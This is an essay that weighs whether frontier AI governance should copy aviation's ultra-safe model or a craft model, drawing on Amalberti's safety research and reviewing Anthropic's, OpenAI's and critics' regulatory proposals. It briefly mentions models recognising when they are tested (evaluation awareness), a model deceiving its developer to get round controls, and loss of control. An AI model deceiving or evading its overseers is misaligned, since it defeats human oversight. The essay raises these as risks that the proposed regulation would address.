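# Whether AI governance should follow aviation's ultra-safe model or an adaptive craft model of safety

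## The three safety models and what following aviation would mean for AI

Safety science studies how organisations that do hazardous work keep accidents rare. Researchers in the field have long disputed whether there is a single best way to do this, or whether a fishing boat and an airliner need different kinds of safety. The dispute now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People cite commercial aviation most readily as an example because its fatal accidents are so rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put the rate for 2021 to 2025 at one for every 5.6 million flights. The worry is that airlines reached this level with rules that suit a mature and stable industry, and that frontier AI development is not yet mature or stable.

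Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from medicine, where hospitals have heard for decades that they should become as safe as airlines. Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, replied that different work calls for different safety strategies, and described three. In the ultra-adaptive, or craft, model, skilled individuals accept risk and rely on their own judgement. In the high-reliability model, trained teams manage risk together. In the ultra-safe model, standard procedures and outside supervision keep people away from risk altogether.

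### Fishing boats, operating theatres and airlines

A deep-sea fishing skipper makes money by going out when and where the valuable fish are, often in the riskiest conditions. The skipper's power on board comes more from skill and past catches than from rank. Crews are small, written procedures are few, and newcomers learn by working beside someone experienced. When the weather turns bad, the skipper keeps fishing and copes with the conditions. Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin (2008), in *Articulating the Differences Between Safety and Resilience*, put 34 skippers through a simulated fishing campaign that forced them to choose between safety and the catch. Once out of harbour, they never gave up fishing, even in extreme conditions or when the catch was poor. But they used many expert tactics to reduce the danger as they worked.

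Rules imposed from outside are a poor fit for fishing. *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* (Amalberti, 2013) describes skippers who deliberately switch off their anti-collision equipment because it broadcasts their position and rivals can follow them to the fish.

Staff in an operating theatre also face danger every day, but they don't seek it out. Power lies with the team. Any member who notices a hazard tells the others, and members may depart from the procedure if the change makes sense to the group and everyone hears about it. They train together, rehearsing routines that leave room for adjustment. After a failure, they mainly ask how to handle the same situation better next time. This way of working needs support. Vincent and Amalberti remark that an emergency surgery team may manage it on a well-staffed Tuesday morning but fall back on individual improvisation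 on a Sunday night without senior colleagues or a laboratory.

In scheduled airlines, regulators and supervisors outside the cockpit hold much of the power. Pilots train to a common standard in known routines, including those for emergencies such as an engine fire. In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) call such a professional an "equivalent actor", meaning that one can replace another without changing the risk and that passengers do not care who is flying.

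The most distinctive feature of aviation's model is that airlines don't fly in bad conditions. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010, European aircraft stayed on the ground. In ordinary weeks, the same principle works through limits on weather and traffic, a list of equipment an aircraft must have to depart, and restrictions on the types of aircraft each pilot may fly. Pilots may not exceed these limits even when they are competent to do so. This causes delays and cancellations for passengers.

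Amalberti roughly estimates that people in aviation refuse the task or wait for better conditions 40% of the time, follow the procedure in good conditions 55% of the time, and improvise the remaining 2 to 5% of the time. In medicine, by the same estimate, people refuse or wait only 5 to 10% of the time and improvise 55% of the time. Amalberti gives no data for these figures, so they are an expert's impression. If they are even roughly right, a hospital that copied airlines' checklists but not their practice of refusing or waiting would leave out something airlines do 40% of the time.

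The models differ in how much they rely on controlled safety, which comes from rules, procedures and supervision, and managed safety, which comes from people's ability to handle unforeseen situations. Morel and colleagues conclude that making a system safer always increases controlled safety at the expense of managed safety. A simulation with 34 skippers is weak evidence for "always", but the trade-off is plausible because people who seldom meet unforeseen situations get little practice in handling them.

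### What the risk figures can bear

The risks of such different trades can be compared per exposure, which is one unit of activity in which an accident could happen, such as a flight, an operation or a request to an AI model. Amalberti puts the chance of disaster per exposure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the craft model, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the high-reliability model, and below 1 in a million for the ultra-safe model.

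These figures are orders of magnitude, and they depend heavily on the unit. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives 88.8 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in American fishing and hunting, about 1 in 1,100 a year and 27 times the rate for all workers. *Safety at sea* (2023) puts the death rate in British fishing at roughly 100 times that of the general workforce. But if an American crew makes fifty trips a year, the risk per person per trip is about 1 in 56,000, which puts fishing in the high-reliability band even though the work is no safer. Amalberti and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty (airlines count departures, air forces count flight hours, road statistics use distance) and say they rely on the ranking more than on the values. The ranking is probably sound, but AI can't be placed in it until people agree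 on what counts as an exposure to AI.

Vincent and Amalberti make the bolder claim that the best and worst operators within any one model differ in safety by about a factor of ten, and that a trade can improve by roughly that much without changing models. If frontier AI were a craft with one disaster per 1,000 exposures, better experts and tools might bring it to one in 10,000, but going much further would require organising the work differently.

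The evidence for the factor of ten is thin, consisting of a few comparisons between operators. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary by a factor of 4 among French ship owners and 9 worldwide. In oil and gas extraction, they range from 12 to 130 deaths per 100,000 workers. For airlines, the 2011 figures used show a twelvefold gap between Western and African countries. The latest airline figures fit the claim less well. IATA reports 0.16 accidents per million flights in 2025 for carriers from North Asia and 7.86 for carriers from Africa, a 49-fold difference, and the five-year averages are just as far apart. The definition of an accident has changed since the 2011 figures, and North Asia's rate is based on a single accident. Still, either safety varies far more within the ultra-safe model than the claim allows, or some airlines fly under aviation's international rules without really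 belonging to the model.

The argument also has a logical gap, because the spread between operators shows how far the weaker ones could catch up but doesn't limit how much the best could improve. The factor of ten is best treated as a rule of thumb, based on the sensible idea that very large gains tend to come from reorganising the work.

Industries rarely reorganise in this way without outside pressure. Vincent and Amalberti's example is the chemical industry, which moved to the high-reliability model after the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy and the European directive that followed in 1982. Regulators and governments forced the change, and the industry gave up some flexibility in return for safety. Working conditions also have to become more stable, and workers have to accept the new model. Strict procedures in deep-sea fishing might save lives, Amalberti writes, but they would kill off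 the profession.

Amalberti's position on whether one organisation can use several models at once seems to have changed. The 2013 text says flatly that the models cannot be mixed, but the 2016 chapter describes a single healthcare team working in all three ways in one afternoon. The two can be reconciled if the 2013 warning is about mixing models within a single task. Teaching airline pilots to depart from procedure may weaken what makes them safe, whereas a hospital can run a standardised blood transfusion service alongside a trauma team that improvises. The craft model still has rules. Vincent and Amalberti insist that even the most adaptive work rests on a core of procedures that people follow strictly, and that the skill lies in identifying them.

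### Two kinds of craft

"Craft" has two meanings in this literature, and the risks attached to them differ about a hundredfold. Morel and colleagues call their fishing skippers craftspeople, which places craft at the dangerous end of the scale. Amalberti and colleagues place the craftsman in the middle and the pioneer at the dangerous end. The pioneer recognises no limit on performance and runs a risk near 1 in 100. Their examples are mountaineers who have climbed more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres, whose risk of death is above 1 in 30, and surgeons who attempt the most complex repairs of children's hearts. Their craftsman is the ordinary surgeon, at about 1 in 10,000. This surgeon accepts limits on discretion and works in a team, but still sells a personal skill and is chosen by name. The anaesthetist, by contrast, is an equivalent actor, and the risk with healthy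 patients is close to 1 in a million.

The craft model, meaning the ultra-adaptive model, therefore covers pioneers, and includes surgeons only at its safe edge. Someone who calls frontier AI a craft and wants to leave it to its experts may be thinking of surgeons while describing pioneers. Surgeons owe their safety record partly to limits on which operations they may perform and to others having done most of those operations many times before.

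More expertise does not obviously close the gap. Amalberti argues in *Professionals, experts, and super experts* that experts take more risks and have more accidents than the average person. Pariès disputes in *Is expertise dangerous?* that expertise is the cause. Both could be partly right, since the best people get the hardest cases and a weaker practitioner might have done worse with them.

It also matters who gets hurt. Amalberti would let fishing skippers keep their own model because their accidents do little damage outside the profession, but finds the same choice much harder to defend in medicine, where the patient bears the risk. Frontier AI is like medicine in this respect, or worse, because a serious failure could harm people who have never dealt with the company.

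### Where in AI work a model could apply

"AI development" covers several activities, which need not share a safety model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a useful first distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety concerns a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns what a general model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineering deals with downstream safety, while most work on frontier AI deals with upstream safety.

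A developer first trains a model by running very large amounts of data through it on thousands of chips, then trains it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. After training, staff or outsiders run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Unlike an aircraft, a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its behaviour in tests is then a weaker guide to its behaviour in use.

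Before the public sees a model, the developer's staff often use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to internal systems. The developer then releases it, either through a service that the developer can switch off or as files that anyone can download. After release, customers operate the model, building it into products the developer may know little about.

An AI developer carries out only a few large training runs a year, each somewhat different from the last, while customers send millions of requests. Operating a model is therefore much more like airline flying than training one is. The airlines' safety record also covers only operation. IATA excludes test flights from its accident count, so the rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights covers finished aircraft in routine service and doesn't measure the risk of developing a new one. Much of the danger people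 fear from frontier AI, however, lies in development.

### Aviation's institutions and its way of working

People who want AI to follow aviation may mean that it should copy aviation's institutions or its way of working. In aviation, officials certify before use that products and organisations meet set requirements, auditors check that airlines keep to their standards, independent investigators study accidents and near misses, and an authority can ground aircraft. The way of working relies on fixed procedures, interchangeable staff and a refusal to operate in dangerous conditions.

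In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, calls for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with testing, auditing and the power to block or reverse a release. Adopting these institutions from aviation would not require AI researchers to become interchangeable or to work from a manual. A proposal can also include some of these institutional features without the others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in a rival proposal from OpenAI could not block a deployment.

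Surgery has institutions that control practice, but it doesn't work the way airlines do. Hospitals decide which operations a surgeon may perform, and the surgeon remains a craftsman. Some surgical units partly follow the airline way of working without an aviation-style authority over them. They only do cataracts or hernias, select their patients carefully and get very consistent results. An AI company could likewise fix its own release procedure and refuse to depart from it, whether or not the law required it.

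An authority can also choose between prescriptive and goal-based rules. A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do or which technical limit it must meet. A goal-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. The company must justify its method, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator with full power to ground systems could use either kind of rule, so strong oversight does not require many detailed rules.

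It is hard to tell how much the institutions achieve by themselves. IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on its audit registry and 2.55 for the rest, but careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit. Investigation is less consistent than aviation's reputation suggests. Only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 met states' treaty obligations, and only 19% did in Africa. The power to ground aircraft would work for AI only in some cases. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall model files that thousands of people have already downloaded. Blocking a release also comes too late for harm that begins during training or internal use.

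Whether AI should borrow aviation's institutions, its way of working, or both depends on which of the three safety models fits each stage of frontier development in late 2026. It also depends on whether AI would face two problems that emerged late in very safe industries: new rules that bring diminishing gains, and accidents so rare and unusual that each one teaches little about the next.

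## What companies, critics and researchers propose

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This went well beyond the earlier position of his company, Anthropic, which had mainly wanted lawmakers to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The argument over his proposal depends largely on two factual questions: whether anyone can yet measure the dangers, and whether a government would fairly use a power to block models.

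### Anthropic's move from disclosure to blocking

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the earlier caution with two ideas about regulation. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people build biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless work while missing the worst risks.

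Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that fixed lists of requirements for future models have gone wrong there several times. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the company discovers large risks that weren't on the list. The 95% figure is illustrative, and Amodei has an interest in flexible rules. Still, his account is first-hand testimony that fixed rules can become outdated even when the people who wrote them also build the models and can change the rules whenever they like, which is much harder for legislatures.

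Anthropic's choice of transparency rested partly on a judgement about what people knew and partly on what it thought it could get. In a December 2026 post, reproduced in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei recalls the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024. He judged that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company became neutral. He spent weeks on amendments but failed to win the other companies over. California's later transparency law, SB 53, was weaker than the draft Anthropic had wanted, for much the same reason.

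By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had arrived. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and security specialists. He now wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests pointed to unacceptable risk. Companies would have to report safety incidents in these areas promptly.

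This case depends on the claim that the risks are now definite enough to test for, and the evidence for that is stronger for some risks than for others. Mythos is strong evidence on cyberattacks, but Amodei writes only that the risk from biological weapons may follow soon and that loss of control may not be far behind. By the standard he applied in 2024, cybersecurity is ready for binding tests and the other areas are less clearly ready. Amodei does give a good reason not to wait for equal proof in biology: attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders, and a catastrophe could be much larger.

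Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes detailed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish an opinion. Developers would report critical incidents within 15 days, including some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get round the developer's controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

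The framework is less like aviation than the essay's comparison suggests, because it has no step at which an official must approve a model before release. Instead, an agency could act when it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published its reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed.

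The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Developers would write their own safety frameworks, so most of the rules would be goal-based. Like aviation regulation, Anthropic's proposal includes auditors and gives the agency some power to halt use, but it does not require prior approval.

### The bill that Politico published

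In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

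Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fullest criticism, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Most of the article's criticisms also apply to Anthropic's June framework.

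In June, Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and sometimes assigning them at random, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. The bill would instead let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about leaving assessment to interested parties. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's safety assessment to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed.

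The bill would also give the evaluator's opinion less weight. A finding of significant catastrophic risk was itself grounds for the agency to act under the framework, but the bill would require the Commerce Department to make a separate case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This omission was odd because Anthropic warns about fixed lists, and it had earlier proposed a yearly review of which developers the rules cover and left room for an agency to update the guidance.

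The sharpest contrast is over state law. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override the states only after enacting a rigorous federal regime, and then narrowly. The bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override the same state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft it grew out of the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that draft harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

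The charge that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's public position is therefore largely right. But Anthropic had listed court enforcement as an option in June, though it had also suggested emergency orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Hashim also finds the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the December post, Amodei concedes that the text overrode too much state law and should not have looked like a complete bill, and says that he had not read it. But he defends the courts' role, arguing, according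 to 凤凰网's translation, that an agency with arbitrary power to block releases is under no pressure to follow a disciplined procedure and may end up more lenient, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge will be more rigorous.

Amodei names no agency that behaved this way. The idea is plausible, but it supports making officials give reasons, which they can do without asking a court first. The FAA can ground aircraft immediately and defend the decision afterwards. The draft also favoured the developer in the hearing. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

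Amodei's position has since moved further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The essay came out on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take over both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposal, federal law would now mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

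The speed limit would be a waiting period during development, giving companies and regulators time to finish their tests when AI systems are helping to build their successors. This is closer to airline practice than anything in the June framework, because it resembles waiting for the weather to clear before a flight. The proposal is based on the assumptions that AI could otherwise improve faster than people can test it, and that the tests will produce useful results given enough time.

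Some critics think even this is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that Anthropic's best practices are anywhere near good enough for superintelligence. If he is right, copying aviation would fail because aviation's methods keep a well-understood machine within known limits, and nobody would know the limits of a superintelligence. Opponents of the aviation model usually give a different reason.

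### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing instruments

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law eight days before Anthropic's framework. The blueprint would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, before release. Large developers would also have to publish reports on how they assess severe risks, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Federal law would adopt the common elements of the state laws and then override those laws.

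The Institute for Security and Technology examined what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. Many of those things do not exist. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and even the methods for testing cyber and biological capability are not settled. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term. There is also no body of certified assessors yet. OpenAI expects CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will be measuring.

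Definitions can take longer than lawmakers expect. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The blueprint also sets a deadline after which a developer may release its model whether or not CAISI has finished testing it. The test would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

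The institute's main concern is that Congress could abolish working state laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. Congress can abolish the laws in a day, but building tests and training assessors takes years. OpenAI's plan thus depends on CAISI producing usable measurements soon, and the institute gives good reasons to doubt that it can.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's proposal, whose four risk areas include loss of control and automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist and proposes to help it grow through funding, standards and perhaps licensing. That is a reasonable way to build a profession, but an evaluator hired within six months of the law's passage, as Anthropic proposes, would have to start work with immature tools. Disclosure is the part of these plans closest to ready, because companies already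 publish safety frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates.

Staffing may be less of an obstacle than in aviation, where inspectors have to cover thousands of aircraft and hundreds of airlines. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for a government team to assess directly, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

### The case against approval before release

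Writers at the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and the International Center for Law and Economics oppose giving officials a veto over new models. They warn of lost options, political misuse and harm to new entrants.

Medicine is the clearest example of how approval requirements can deprive people of options. Officials hear about the victims when they approve a harmful drug but rarely hear from the people a delayed drug would have helped, so asking for another trial is the safer choice for them. Amodei accepts much of this argument for drugs. American and European regulators typically take seven or eight years over a candidate, and he wants them to give up excessive scepticism before AI produces many more candidates. A critic can fairly ask why an AI regulator would not develop the same habits. Delay might do even more harm with AI, since a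 model can become outdated within months and defenders could have used it to find and repair vulnerable software.

The argument works best where people can correct a mistake after release. If a model gives bad tax advice, its developer can fix the model, and courts can order compensation for the people it misled. But nobody can undo an epidemic that a model helped someone start. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI limit their proposals to severe risks. Opponents of approval therefore need to show either that such disasters are very unlikely or that official testing would not prevent them. The gaps that the Institute for Security and Technology found give some support to the second claim.

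Some supporters of regulation also fear political misuse. A government that can block a model can also punish a company it dislikes, or extract favours in return for a quick decision. Hashim describes the leaked bill as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. To limit such misuse, Anthropic proposes that the agency act only on listed violations, hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and be subject to expedited court review. These protections are sensible, but they also slow action against a model that really is dangerous. The leaked bill protected developers so heavily that the government's remaining power might have been nearly useless.

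Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would hurt new entrants and lock in its own dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the June proposals would revive this accusation. In the December post, Amodei says he read up on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and found that it happens in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in ways that make little sense. He does not explain his reasoning in the post.

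Judging by the thresholds, the direct cost of audits would probably not keep a new company out of the market. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay $10 million for audits with 1% of that budget. Delay might hurt more, because a new company has fewer other products to sell while it waits. Influence over the tests is a subtler problem. As the Institute for Security and Technology observes, a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved, which will usually be an established developer.

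### Designs between disclosure and approval

Several researchers have looked for ways to bind developers without prescribing methods too early. The best-known proposal, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends that governments start with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while closely monitoring how developers meet them and building up the regulator's expertise. Specific rules, such as a required protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, would follow as knowledge improved. Such rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clear, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

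Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. All three assumptions still look reasonable in late 2026, although the first now holds less well for cyberattacks. The proposal also needs a regulator that can tell whether a company has satisfied a vague principle. Without one, principles amount to self-regulation, yet a regulator knows least at the stage when it most needs principles.

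Moving from principles to rules would also take longer than the scheme might suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that an American agency can't rewrite binding requirements without publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons. This process protects companies from arbitrary changes and lets outsiders object when the regulator moves too close to industry. But it also means Congress would have to give an agency the power to make rules well before anyone knew what those rules should be. The leaked Anthropic bill withheld that power.

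In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should place duties on large AI developers, identified for example by their research spending, rather than on individual models above a compute threshold. Training compute is a rough guide to danger, because developers can make a model more capable after the main training run or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it secures its models and what it lets them do internally before release.

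This approach covers stages of AI work that a rule about releases would miss. It is consistent with aviation, which certifies airlines as well as aircraft. Its weakness is that it assumes dangerous models will continue to come from a few companies that spend heavily. Anthropic's framework applies only to large models from large companies, which spares small firms but would also miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better.

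Outside auditors would do much of the checking under any of these designs. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the top levels are not yet practical.

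The grades would help prevent the race towards cheap audits that Bullock predicts, because a customer or regulator could see how thorough an audit had been. They would also let the requirements tighten without a new law each time. But an auditor can verify that a company ran its tests and reported them honestly without knowing whether the tests detect the danger. Financial auditors rely on accounting standards that took generations to develop, while AI auditors have few comparable standards.

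In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and be wary of trying to control who can build powerful models. In their view, restricting AI to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure and leave fewer people able to study the technology or defend against it. They expect AI's effects to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take years to change how they work, so there should be time to notice harm and respond.

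Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends more on AI spreading slowly than on any limit to what it can do. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal can use it on the day it comes out. Resilience works well against attacks that defenders can patch against, but less well against biological weapons if Amodei is right about the attacker's advantage. It also takes time to build. Anthropic's framework includes disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which the company warns governments can't improvise in a crisis. OpenAI's blueprint also includes a resilience programme, so governments need not choose between resilience and tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the companies is over whether resilience makes a power to block unnecessary.

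### What expert surveys can show

Experts agree widely on good practice, but we can infer less from this about law. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies developing artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party audits of their models.

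The researchers chose whom to ask, and nearly half of those people did not answer. The survey also predates most of the models and all of the proposals discussed here. Its wording is a bigger limitation, because someone could agree that companies should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them, or a licence that depended on the result. Such a survey is useful evidence of what the profession considers responsible conduct, which could help a court decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. It can't establish that an auditor's tests would catch a dangerous model.

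## What safety theory requires before aviation-style rules can work

Amalberti and colleagues argued in a 2005 paper that the safest industries differ from the rest mainly in what they have agreed to give up. Hospitals that want to be as safe as airlines often start with the airlines' tools, such as incident reports and standard protocols, but Amalberti and colleagues doubted that this would get them very far, because most hazardous industries already use similar tools. The paper lists five barriers that an industry has to cross, roughly in order, to become as safe as airlines, and frontier AI companies have hardly begun to cross the first.

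### The five barriers

Amalberti and colleagues found the barriers by comparing aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, food production, road transport and health care. They counted a trait as a barrier if it appeared in all work at or below a certain level of safety and in none of the work above it. This method can't separate cause from effect. Interchangeable pilots may make flying safe, or flying may have had to become routine before pilots could be interchangeable. The researchers also didn't test the list by removing one barrier from an industry and measuring the result. The list is therefore an informed hypothesis, and the reasons behind each barrier deserve more weight than its place in the order.

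The first barrier is the lack of any limit on maximum performance. An industry crosses it when regulations or its own guidelines stop even the best people from attempting everything they are capable of. A frontier AI company sells capability and competes to have the most of it, so almost by definition it has not crossed this barrier. It may publish a safety framework that sets out when it would stop, but it can rewrite that limit when a rival pulls ahead. Amodei's proposed waiting period for self-improving AI would be a binding limit, because the company could not waive it.

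Limits also have drawbacks. Over two decades, restrictions on who may give blood cut the risk of passing on HIV and hepatitis viruses tenfold, but they excluded so many donors that blood may not be available for someone in traumatic shock. This is a reason to aim limits on AI at particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than at capability in general.

The next barrier is professional autonomy. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) describes a surgeon who is running four hours late and decides to finish the day's list. The surgeon makes no mistake in theatre, but the last patient returns to the ward around midnight, when few nurses are on duty. A training team at an AI company could create the same problem, even if its own work was excellent, by finishing late and keeping the launch date, which leaves the testers three days instead of three weeks. To overcome this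 barrier, the company would have to delay the launch when testers need more time.

Whole companies can give up autonomy as well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators accepted common norms and a system for reporting near misses, because one catastrophe anywhere would have threatened them all. The arrangement was also profitable, since their plants had fewer outages. AI companies have the same reason to fear each other's accidents. But most nuclear operators served separate regions and did not compete for customers, whereas an AI company that slows down can lose its customers within months. Shared fear is therefore less likely to make AI companies accept common norms, and an outside authority would probably have to impose them.

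The third barrier is that professionals must give up the craftsman's outlook and see themselves as interchangeable, or as "equivalent actors". Amalberti and colleagues think this is possible only where conditions are stable, as in pharmacy or planned anaesthesia, and much harder in emergency surgery. They also report that small French companies run a risk of catastrophe worse than 1 in 10,000, while large food manufacturers and airlines are near 1 in a million. They attribute the difference to the small companies' made-to-order products, such as cheese and fireworks, whose quality varies. Frontier models are similar in that each one differs from the last. AI companies also don't treat researchers as interchangeable, since they compete for individuals by name.

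Pilots are equivalent because each has met a standard that others set after long experience. Copies of an AI model doing a company's internal work are more alike than any two pilots, and the company can swap them without anyone noticing, but only because they are identical. They share every flaw, and nobody has certified the original.

The fourth barrier appears in systems that are already fairly safe, where the public and the courts have become less tolerant of accidents. Professionals then protect themselves by imposing restrictions on everyone else. In the 1980s, French blood transfusions infected many patients with HIV. Controls multiplied afterwards, and many doctors chose to use less blood. Transfusion became far safer, but severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared, returned. Someone above the separate departments has to weigh both kinds of harm, a task Amalberti and colleagues call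 system-level arbitration. In an AI company, lawyers might want a model to refuse all medical questions, while the security team wants to keep outside researchers away from it. Each restriction protects the department that asks for it, and only a senior person responsible for the overall result can judge whether together they make anyone safer.

AI companies are under legal and political pressure while they are still racing. That pressure is expected to come later, after an industry has given up unlimited performance and much of its autonomy. Because it has come early, AI companies could develop the defensive habits of a mature industry while still running the risks of a pioneering one.

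The last barrier is that rules accumulate. Aviation keeps adding them and seldom removes any. The remedy is to simplify the rules, which requires knowing which ones work. AI has few binding rules so far, but Amodei describes trivial requirements that absorb most of the compliance effort, which suggests the problem can start early. Lawmakers could make rules easier to remove later by stating which danger each one addresses and when it expires unless renewed.

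Amalberti and colleagues warn that the order of the barriers matters. Aviation worked on the first three in the 1980s and 1990s and then turned to the last two, so a hospital that copies what airlines are doing now is copying the wrong stage. The warning applies at least as strongly to AI, because a detailed rulebook would do little to make a company safer if it had accepted no limit on what it would build.

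### The life cycle of a technology

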